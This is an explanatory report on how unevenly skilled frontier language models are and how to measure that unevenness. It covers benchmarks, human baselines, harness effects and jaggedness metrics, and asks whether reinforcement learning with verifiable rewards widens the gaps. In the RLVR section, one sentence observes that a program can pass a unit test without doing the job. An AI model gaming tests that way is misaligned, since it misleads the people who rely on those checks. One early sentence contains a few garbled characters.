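# Uneven skills in frontier language models: how to measure the gaps, and whether reinforcement learning widens them

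## What uneven skill means and what is being asked

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, having learned from an enormous body of text which pieces tend to come next. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. They now match or beat specialists at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, and how hard a task looks to a person is a poor guide to how well a model will do it. The usual word for this is "jagged", and a model has a jagged profile when its pattern of strong and weak skills differs markedly from the pattern in people.

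*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, gives a current example of uneven skill. It starts from AI's recent work in mathematics, citing formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears on the distribution of prime numbers. One of the test's prompts shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam coming off them (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Several models, from more than one company, get these wrong.

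The best models seldom get these easy questions wrong. The top five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the 544 prompts correctly at a single attempt. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and on a stricter score that requires success across a whole family and over repeated runs, the same five averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on this measure, 92.4%. Questions about images account for 73% of the wrong answers. These rates don't show how often frontier models fail at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for failures. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had missed it at least once in four tries and reviewers found the miss absurd. The test establishes that such failures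 exist and that the best models of late 2026 still have some of them.

### Where the idea comes from

The observation that mach​ine skは uneven is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old remained very hard or impossible. The common explanation for this, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and walking feel effortless because they evolved over millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and so feels like work.

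The mugs and the neon sign fit the paradox well, but other failures do not. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Arithmetic is among the tasks Moravec would have least expected to be hard for a computer. The split between strong and weak skills is therefore not simply one between reasoning and perception, and it has shifted since 2020.

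The word "jagged" entered the subject through an experiment on management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), a working paper published in revised form in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to one of three groups: no AI, access to GPT-4 (the strongest model then available), or access to GPT-4 with a short course on how to prompt it.

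About half of the consultants, 385, worked on a product launch. Their 18 tasks included inventing a shoe for a neglected market, dividing the customers into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts for every task. Three human graders marked each answer from 1 to 10. The average was about 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the course, an improvement of about 32% across the two AI groups. Those groups also completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The consultants who had done worse at baseline gained most.

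The other 373 had to advise a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet and a set of interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes held details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them if a consultant just pasted in the instructions and the files. Consultants without AI chose the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course, an average loss of about 19 percentage points. Although the AI groups were wrong more often, their recommendations scored higher for coherence (6.9 and 7.3, against 5.9 for the control group).

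These scores measure people working with a model, not the model alone. The researchers also designed the brand task, through several rounds of pretesting, so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. One such task can't show how much ordinary consulting lies beyond the model's competence, and GPT-4 is long out of date. The lasting result is narrower. Skilled professionals doing familiar work in their own field could not easily tell whether a task was within the model's competence.

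Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. His example, then two days old, was a leading model that had picked the wrong number when asked for the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consultant experiment, replied within three minutes that their paper had already used "jagged frontier", and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it. By April 2026 the term had reached the *New York Times*, where Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credited it to Karpathy. A jagged frontier is a line between tasks, as a user meets it on a given date, while jagged intelligence is a property of the model and is the one that can sensibly grow or shrink from one generation to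 the next.

### How developers make a model

Training happens in stages, each starting with the network that the previous one produced. Many people suspect that one stage in particular makes models' skills more uneven.

In *pretraining*, the network starts with random values for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 1.39 if *p* was 0.25 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. After a great many such steps, the network is a *base model*, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Its skills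 depend on its training text, sometimes to an odd degree. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small model trained on solutions to scrambled sliding-tile puzzles. The model solved 99.9% of new scrambles but failed on a board one move from completion.

*Supervised fine-tuning* uses the same next-token method on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, each pairing a prompt with a good response. The model learns to give similar responses.

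The two remaining stages are forms of reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers instead of learning from supplied ones, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices and use its predictions as the reward.

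In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a program scores each answer by checking the result, so no person has to read it. If a model writes eight solutions to a coding exercise and three pass the unit tests, those three receive a 1 and the other five a 0. The update then makes the steps that led to the passing solutions more likely. Raschka explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that "verifiable" means a deterministic procedure can label an answer correct or incorrect. Mathematics and code are the usual cases.

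Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, dates the first three stages to between 2020 and 2022 and the rise of RLVR to 2025, though OpenAI's o1 first demonstrated it in late 2024. He describes supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as short stages that use little computing power, whereas RLVR can run for far longer because its reward is objective. He says RLVR gave so much capability for the money that laboratories used computing power on it that they had meant for pretraining. He attributes most of the progress of 2025 to longer reinforcement learning runs on models of about the same size. Karpathy is a well-placed observer, but he gives no figures. He also calls such rewards "non-gameable", which is too strong, because a unit test checks only what its writer thought to check, and a program can pass it without doing the job.

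The suspicion about RLVR follows from this. In a separate essay, *Verifiability*, Karpathy says a model can practise a task only if it can start afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Puzzles with correct answers meet these conditions. Creative work, strategic work, and tasks that combine world knowledge with context and common sense mostly do not, so progress on them has to come from imitation or from whatever carries over from other training. Karpathy therefore expects capability to "spike" around the checkable domains. Morris and colleagues suggest more cautiously that supervised fine-tuning and RLVR might both have this effect, and that more or different pretraining data might even out a model's skills, but they tested neither idea.

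### Four meanings of "the gap is widening"

Someone who says that the gap is widening from one model generation to the next may mean any of these:

(a) The model's scores on different skills lie further apart than its predecessor's did, on a scale such as percent correct.

(b) The model's profile departs further from the human one.

(c) The model's strong skills improve faster than its weak ones.

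(d) The model's results on near-identical tasks differ more.

The first two differ because people's skills are uneven too. Nearly everyone can count mugs, but few can do competition mathematics. Morris and colleagues therefore treat a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people, however far apart its raw scores are. Here are three skills with invented scores, in percent correct.

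| | People | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a photo | 90 | 55 | 95 |
| Summarising a report | 70 | 60 | 85 |
| Competition mathematics | 20 | 65 | 75 |
| Standard deviation of the three scores | 29.4 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Standard deviation of the three differences from people | – | 33.4 | 21.6 |

The standard deviation measures how far a set of numbers typically lies from its average. For the scores, it doubles from 4.1 in the older model to 8.2 in the newer one, so the gap has widened in sense (a). Subtracting the human score from each gives differences of −35, −10 and +45 for the older model and +5, +15 and +55 for the newer one. The standard deviation of these differences drops by about a third. The gap has therefore narrowed in sense (b), because the newer model is better than people at everything by more similar amounts. If the order of the models were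 reversed, the gap would narrow in sense (a) and widen in sense (b).

The same numbers distinguish (a) from (c). The older model's weakest skill, counting, gained 40 points, while its strongest, mathematics, gained 10. Counting overtook mathematics and moved far enough ahead that the spread grew, even though the skill that started strongest had improved less. The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose belongs with (b) because it puts every score on a human scale before measuring spread.

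Sense (d) is independent of all this. A model might average 97% on both counting and reading signs and still miss one rewording of a question whose other versions it gets right. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, treats this as close to the central issue, because a person's ability at one thing often predicts ability at similar things, and current AI's does not.

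One argument is that we can ignore all four and watch only the level. *The Shape of AI*, Mollick's late-2025 essay in One Useful Thing, attributes it to the writer Tomas Pueyo. He argues that human ability stays about where it is while model ability grows quickly, so even a model's relatively weak skills will eventually exceed any person's, and by then nobody will care about the spread. Mollick doubts this because some weaknesses hardly improve (models do not permanently learn from new tasks, for instance) and a job can stall at its weakest step. He cites a study in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are large syntheses of medical evidence. This represented about 12 work-years, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These limits accounted for less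 than 1% of the errors, but they were enough to keep a person in the process. The obstacle is partly one of access, though, and an email account might remove it without any new skill. Morris and colleagues make the relevant distinction between a model alone and a system with tools, whose skill profiles may differ. The disagreement with Pueyo depends on whether the weak skills are improving slowly or not at all, which neither (a) nor (b) would settle.

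### What the evidence can reach

Claim (c) is the easiest to check, because checking it requires only the scores of successive models on the same tests. Mollick points to one such comparison, in which scores for reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning rose quickly while those for memory barely improved. But equal gains in points need not be equal gains in skill, since going from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of the errors and going from 45% to 55% removes less than a fifth. Also, as Karpathy notes in the year-end review, benchmarks are checkable almost by design, which lets laboratories train on similar tasks. Published scores may therefore overstate how fast a skill has grown beyond the test itself.

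Researchers can test claim (a) with the same scores if percent correct on one test is comparable to percent correct on another. Often it is not, and then the answer can depend on the choice of scale. Testing claim (b) also requires the average and variation of a defined group of people on every task, and few benchmarks include both. Morris and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was yet measuring jaggedness, and their own worked example covers two tasks. Testing claim (d) requires repeated runs and reworded versions of each question, which Kelly and colleagues now have for 18 models. Their results show how large the inconsistency is in late 2026. To find out whether it is growing, researchers would need to run the same test on successive generations of models.

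None of the four claims is about cause. A new generation of models usually differs from the last in pretraining data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at once, so a profile that grew more jagged after 2025 would fit Karpathy's explanation and several others equally well. To isolate the effect of RLVR, a researcher has to measure one model's skills, apply only RLVR, and measure the skills again.

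## Choosing the skills and the human baseline

Any measure of a model's unevenness depends on the skills it includes and the people the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose the skills.

The first approach borrows headings such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge from research on human cognition. Psychologists have refined these headings for decades, and the leading schemes have ten to twenty at the top level. That is few enough to read at a glance, but with many fewer, a strong skill and a weak one could be averaged together, hiding the gap between them. Because the headings describe people, they may leave out abilities that models have and people lack. A good score for, say, working memory also may not mean that a model will do well at jobs for which people need working memory.

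A list of practical skills, such as writing, coding and mathematics, is easier to interpret for someone deciding whether to use a model, and many benchmarks already fit it. But it is hard to decide how many skills to include. The American occupational database O\*NET has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart, ESCO, has about 14,000 skills. Nobody can test all of those, and a shorter list depends on the judgement of whoever chose it. Jobs also change, partly because of AI, so the list may become outdated.

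The third option, deployed impacts, starts from what people use models for, or from what those uses are worth. It suits policymakers but lags behind the technology. It also has a selection problem, because people presumably stop giving a model the tasks it does badly, so those tasks drop out of the record.

Comparing model generations requires using the same list of skills for each, which favours the cognitive option. Researchers have also used that option to publish complete profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

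### Ten domains from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of skills comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities based on about a century of factor analysis. In factor analysis, psychologists give many people many tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability.

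The framework has ten broad domains worth 10 points each, divided among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, deduction is worth 2 points, induction 4, working out what other people know or believe 2, planning 1, and picking up an unstated rule from feedback 1. Evaluators choose tasks that fit the skill descriptions, rather than using a fixed set of questions, and judge the model's results. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different evaluators may reach different totals.

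| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

(An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58.)

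Some of these scores depend more on what kinds of input a model can take in than on how well it thinks. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4 zeros for vision and hearing because they treat it as unable to handle images or sound. Those two domains account for 10 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4.

The 10-point ceiling matters more when measuring whether unevenness is growing. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves open conjectures could not score higher. The ceiling is reasonable for finding where a model falls short of an educated adult, but it hides further gains in the model's best skills. Once the strongest domains reach the ceiling, only scores in the weaker ones can rise, so successive models will tend to look less uneven even if their best skills are pulling further ahead. The scoring is also coarse. Both models got 0 out of 4 for avoiding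 hallucinations (made-up facts), so a real reduction in hallucinations might not change the score.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, made to reward breadth. They recommend reporting the whole profile because a model could total 90% and still be unable to store a new memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes the objection further. The list of domains has some independence because nobody promoting an AI system can revise Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. But the total does not have the theory's authority, because evaluators still choose the weights, the rule for adding up the domains, and how to adapt human tests to machines.

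The choice and grouping of domains can change the results substantially. Three of the ten domains concern memory and one concerns speed. If an evaluator merges the memory domains into one, leaves out speed and weights the remaining seven equally, GPT-4's total rises from 27% to 29% and GPT-5's from 57% to 70%. The gap between the two models grows from 30 points to 41, although no underlying score has changed.

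That regrouping is plausible. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, counts memory once and treats speed separately. Its ten faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. An evaluator would give private, independently checked tests to a model and to a sample of people, then work out what percentage of the people the model beats on each faculty. The result is a profile with no overall score, so the evaluator doesn't have to weight the faculties against each other, but still has to combine the tests within each one. The percentages also have a ceiling, because a model that already beats everyone in the sample can't score any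 higher.

There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models on either list. The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe hypothetical systems, and tests for several faculties did not exist when it appeared. Google's blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest to design tests for five of the ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

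### Rating tasks instead of grouping them

Both lists are based on the assumption that a test filed under reasoning mostly measures reasoning. Lexin Zhou and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, avoid that assumption with a method called ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels). They rate every question on 18 scales for demands such as attention, comprehension, kinds of reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. A written rubric defines the levels on each scale. A chemistry question might rate high on scientific knowledge and low on logical reasoning. The researchers then plot a model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale to see where the model starts to fail.

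The ADeLe Team also used these ratings to compare the abilities that 14 existing benchmarks were meant to test with those that their questions actually tested. The overlap was highest, at 40%, for a science benchmark called SciBench, and was zero for nine of the 14, including sets of questions from the SAT and the American law school admission test. A gap between two benchmark scores may therefore be weak evidence of a gap in the skills the benchmarks are named after.

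Zhou and colleagues tested the scales by predicting whether each of 15 models would answer a question correctly, based on how well the model's profile matched the question's demands. They measured accuracy as the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from familiar tasks, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for new tasks.

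The ADeLe Team argues that the frameworks of Hendrycks and Burnell cannot predict this well because they lack such scales. The team reports no attempt to make predictions from either framework, so this remains a conjecture. Its objection to running factor analysis on models is stronger. If every model of a generation has a skill, or every model lacks it, the skill explains none of the differences between models and the analysis will miss it. Long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, is the kind of weakness it would miss.

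The most advanced model in the published ADeLe profiles is OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the team has called for a new version of ADeLe. A profile shows which demands a model can meet, but not how far the model differs from people, unless people answer the same rated questions.

### Which tests exist

Whichever list of skills an evaluator chooses, they usually have to fill it with existing tests. Many of these cover skills where answers are easy to check, so they are not a fair sample. Burnell and colleagues find useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that abilities missing from standard training data are also missing from the laboratories' benchmarks. If that is right, the skills models learn worst are the least likely to be tested, and the measured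 spread between skills will be smaller than the real one.

Leaving skills off the list can also hide weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical abilities. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) includes them and cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Either choice is defensible, but including physical abilities adds a very low score to the profile.

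Other tests exaggerate the unevenness because their designers looked for things that models could not do. Two such tests are *Humanity's First Exam* and the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI series. The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples. The third, launched in March 2026, consists of small games that come without instructions. R&D World reports that every frontier system tested at launch scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

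An evaluator who had included this test from the start would have seen a large gap in March and a much smaller one six months later. Much of that improvement may be real, but a test on which every model scores near zero can only show improvement, so including it biases the comparison towards a shrinking gap. The foundation also releases harder versions as models advance, and anyone who switches to each one immediately will find a large gap every time. It is safer to choose the tests before seeing any results, or at least to calculate the spread with and without the tests chosen because models failed them.

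### Average adult, skilled generalist or expert

The choice of people to compare a model with can matter as much as the choice of tests. Morris and colleagues mainly consider average adults, for whom data are easier to get, and experts, who make a better comparison for professional or dangerous skills, such as writing code for a cyberattack. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because many real tasks need knowledge that people normally acquire through education. A skilled generalist, meaning a capable person working outside their own field, falls between the average adult and the expert.

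On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, how a model compares with people depends heavily on which people are the baseline. Skilled generalists score 22% and experts in the relevant subject 81%. A model that scored 50% would beat the generalists by 28 points and trail the experts by 31. The best model, at 94.6%, leads the generalists by 73 points and the experts by 13. The generalists score below the 25% expected from blind guessing because the compilers kept only questions that most non-experts had got wrong, so their score partly reflects how the questions were chosen.

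On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzle test, whether strong models score above or below people still depends on the human baseline. The public leaderboard gives the human score as 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, explains that this means at least two people solved each task (sometimes only part of it), out of the nine or ten who typically tried. On the 120 tasks used for the leaderboard, an average of about 4.8 people succeeded per task, which puts the typical tester at 53% or lower. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, which is 15 points below the leaderboard's human score but at least 32 points above the typical tester's.

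Other human figures have been reported for the same test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives a success rate of 62% over 13,405 recorded attempts, and the test's technical paper gives a higher average of 75%, apparently because it includes easier practice tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also puts the best verified commercial systems far below the human baseline at the end of 2025, whereas the forum post counts GPT-5.2, at 52.9%, as having already passed it. Much of that disagreement is over how well people do on the test. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 91.25% on the competition's own private tasks this December, which is above all of these averages but below the human panel's 100%.

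Using different human baselines within one profile causes the most serious errors. Suppose a single model had scored both the 94.6% on GPQA Diamond and the 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

| Human baselines used | Lead on GPQA Diamond | Lead on ARC-AGI-2 | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled generalist (22%) and typical tester (53%) | +73 | +32 | 41 |
| Expert (81%) and best-case panel (100%) | +13 | −15 | 28 |
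| Skilled generalist (22%) and best-case panel (100%) | +73 | −15 | 88 |

In the third row, the model looks more than twice as uneven as in either of the others. Evaluators can easily make this mistake because they tend to use whatever human score each benchmark reports.

Morris and colleagues' own example also mixes human groups, but in a way that makes the model look less uneven. It places Gemini 2.5 Pro about two standard deviations above people in mathematics and one below in visual puzzles. The mathematics group was students who sat the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest they qualified for by doing well in an earlier round, while the puzzle group was workers recruited online, who averaged 64.2%. Ordinary adults would do far worse in the contest, so using them for both skills would have put the model much further above people in mathematics and made it look more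 uneven.

Even a consistent baseline does not describe any one person. If the baseline uses a separate expert for each subject, no individual has the experts' combined range. If it uses the median person, most people would still fail to beat it on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. Only one person in 1,024 would succeed if the ten were unrelated, though the true share is higher because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

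### How good the human data are, and who gets which tools

Human scores often rest on very few people. Two people attempted the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scoring 97% and 98%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports two to ten people per task for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a much larger study, with 458 members of the public, but most games had only 10 to 15 players. If five out of ten people solve a game, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 24% and 76%.

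The foundation also removed or revised games that proved too hard, keeping only those that at least two people had beaten. This is why it says people can solve 100% of the games. Its figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. Motivation may have lowered this rate. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard one. The forum post makes the same point about ARC-AGI-2. Expert baselines have a similar weakness. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes that experts took its benchmarks with limited time and that the tasks were closed-ended.

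ARC-AGI-3's scoring narrows the human baseline further by comparing the number of moves a model needs on a level with the median among only the people who completed it. The foundation originally used the second-best player instead. Switching to the median and changing the cap on each level's score together raised results by only about half a percentage point, so this choice of baseline made little difference.

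The software around the model mattered far more. A model plays these games through a harness, a program that shows it the screen and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

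It isn't obvious which harness is fair. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so discarding the model's reasoning gives it a handicap that the human players didn't have. But the human players had no scratch pad, and in a further set-up Astra could also write and run its own code. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the model. That makes the comparison fair but can change the skill being tested, since a history quiz with internet access measures searching more than memory. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more generally that a model can use a long input window to make up for having no lasting memory, or a search engine to make up for unreliable recall.

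Morris and colleagues avoid some of this by comparing the model alone with unaided people, though Burnell and colleagues expect that to become impractical as developers build tools into their systems. A comparison between generations should at least run the old and new models in the same harness at the same reasoning effort. At its low-effort setting, Astra scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in the other, and an evaluator who changed harness between generations could mistake that difference for a new skill.

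## Computing the spread, and why measures disagree

Given a list of skills and a human score for each, one can measure a model's unevenness by putting its scores on a common scale and calculating how far apart they lie. Reasonable ways of doing this can give different answers about whether a new model is more or less uneven than the one before it. The differences come from choices that are easy to overlook, such as whether to cap very high scores and whether to count in percentage points.

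### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues begin by turning each score into a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The z-score is (x − μ) / σ, where x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation. The 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination is marked out of 15. With the human average put at 6.24 and the standard deviation at 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 13.20 gives a z-score of (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99.

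Converting scores to z-scores removes their units. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal amounts. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that multiplying such a scale by a positive number and adding a constant loses no information. Z-scores stay the same under these changes, so it doesn't matter whether the examination is marked out of 15 or 100. They do change if the scale is stretched more in some places than in others.

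The next step is clipping. An evaluator picks a limit C, for example 3, and counts any z-score above 3 as 3 and any below −3 as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ − m)² ]

N is the number of skills, z′ is the clipped z-score for each skill, and m is the average of those scores. J is 0 if the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every skill. It reaches its maximum, C, when half the scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit. ΔJ, the change between generations, is the new model's J minus the old model's, so a positive value means the profile has become more jagged.

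Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests, the mathematics examination and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (out of 15) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual puzzles | 41% | 75% |
| Mathematics, z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles, z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

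With only two skills, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. J is about 0.60 lower for the newer model, so its skills are more even on this pair of tests, mainly because it caught up on the puzzles.

Two tasks can illustrate the method but can't show a trend, and these two made a fall in J likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.8 marks short of full marks in mathematics, so its successor could add at most 0.51 to that z-score, but could add up to 2.59 on the puzzles. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47, entirely because of the tests and the people who took them. Full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles.

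Dividing by human variation causes a different problem on tasks that almost everyone can do. Suppose people average 98% on a counting test, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model that scores 40% has a z-score of −29, and one that scores 90% has a z-score of −4. With C at 3, both count as −3, so improving from 40% to 90% would not change J, even though this is the kind of task that makes people call models jagged. If every person gets full marks, σ is zero and the z-score is undefined.

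### How clipping can reverse the answer

Clipping prevents one vastly superhuman skill from determining J almost by itself. Another reason to clip is that there is little human data on very high z-scores. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the average, and about one in 3.5 million is more than five above it, so no ordinary sample of people can show what a z-score of 5 means in human terms.

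But the limit C can make a growing gap appear to shrink. If a model has z-scores of 2.5 on one skill and −1 on another, and its successor scores 5 and 0.5, the true gap grows from 3.5 to 4.5. With C at 3, the 5 is reduced to 3, so the measured gap shrinks from 3.5 to 2.5. J is half the gap, so it falls from 1.75 to 1.25 when it should rise to 2.25.

In this example, the measured spread narrows if the limit is below 4 and widens if it is above 4. Morris and colleagues accept that a fixed limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. The 99th percentile corresponds to a limit of about 2.3 and the 99.9th to about 3.1, so both would wrongly show a narrowing here.

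The median absolute deviation reduces the effect of extreme values without a cutoff. It is the median distance between each skill's score and the median score. For z-scores of −1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 9, the median is 1, the distances are 2, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 8, and the median absolute deviation is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the 9 rose to 20. This makes the measure useful for describing the typical skill, but not for detecting a sudden spike in one ability.

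An easy precaution is to calculate J with several limits and with no limit. If the sign of ΔJ depends on the limit, we can't tell from the data whether the model has become more jagged. This precaution has no effect when the test has a low ceiling. For example, nobody can score more than 2.50 standard deviations above the average on the mathematics examination, so a limit of 3 never applies to it.

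### Percentage points or log-odds

Measures of the spread can disagree even when the calculation leaves people out. Suppose a newer model improves from 90% to 99% on its stronger skill and from 50% to 70% on its weaker one.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger skill | 90% | 99% |
| Weaker skill | 50% | 70% |
| Gap in percentage points | 40 | 29 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.2 | 3.7 |

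The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% success rate is odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 2.2 for 90%, 4.6 for 99%, 0 for 50% and 0.85 for 70%. If one skill improves from 90% to 99% and another from 50% to 70%, the gap between them shrinks from 40 to 29 percentage points but grows from 2.2 to about 3.7 in log-odds.

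Both descriptions are accurate. The weaker skill gained more successes per hundred attempts (20 against 9), but the stronger skill's failures fell by a larger proportion (nine tenths against two fifths). Which measure matters more depends on the work. For someone automating long jobs, the gap between the two skills has become much wider. If a job requires the same skill 20 times in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, the chance of completing it rises from 12% to 82% for the stronger skill and stays below 0.1% for the weaker one.

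The gap between two tasks in percentage points can also change while the gap in log-odds stays the same. If an easy task and a hard task are always 4 log-odds apart, and a model steadily improves by the same number of log-odds on both, its scores might go from 50% on the easy task and 2% on the hard one to 88% and 12%, and then to 98% and 50%. The gap in percentage points rises from 48 to 76 and then falls back to 48, so the easy task seems to gain more at first and the hard task seems to gain more later.

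In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real data from METR, an organisation that times people on software tasks and then tests which of those tasks models can complete. Models' gains appeared to move towards harder tasks over the years. A statistical model with a single rising ability, measured in log-odds, reproduced most of that shift, so they attribute it largely to scores on the easier tasks approaching their maximum.

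Some of the apparent change remained when Meng and colleagues looked at competitive programming, using results for 66 models on 1,055 problems. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then used that estimate to predict how it would do on the hard ones. Models released after September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, beat the prediction by about 0.40 log-odds, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. This result concerns difficulty within one skill, and Meng and colleagues do not claim that reasoning training caused it. But it shows that a change in a model's profile can remain after a change of measurement scale, even if most of the apparent change does not.

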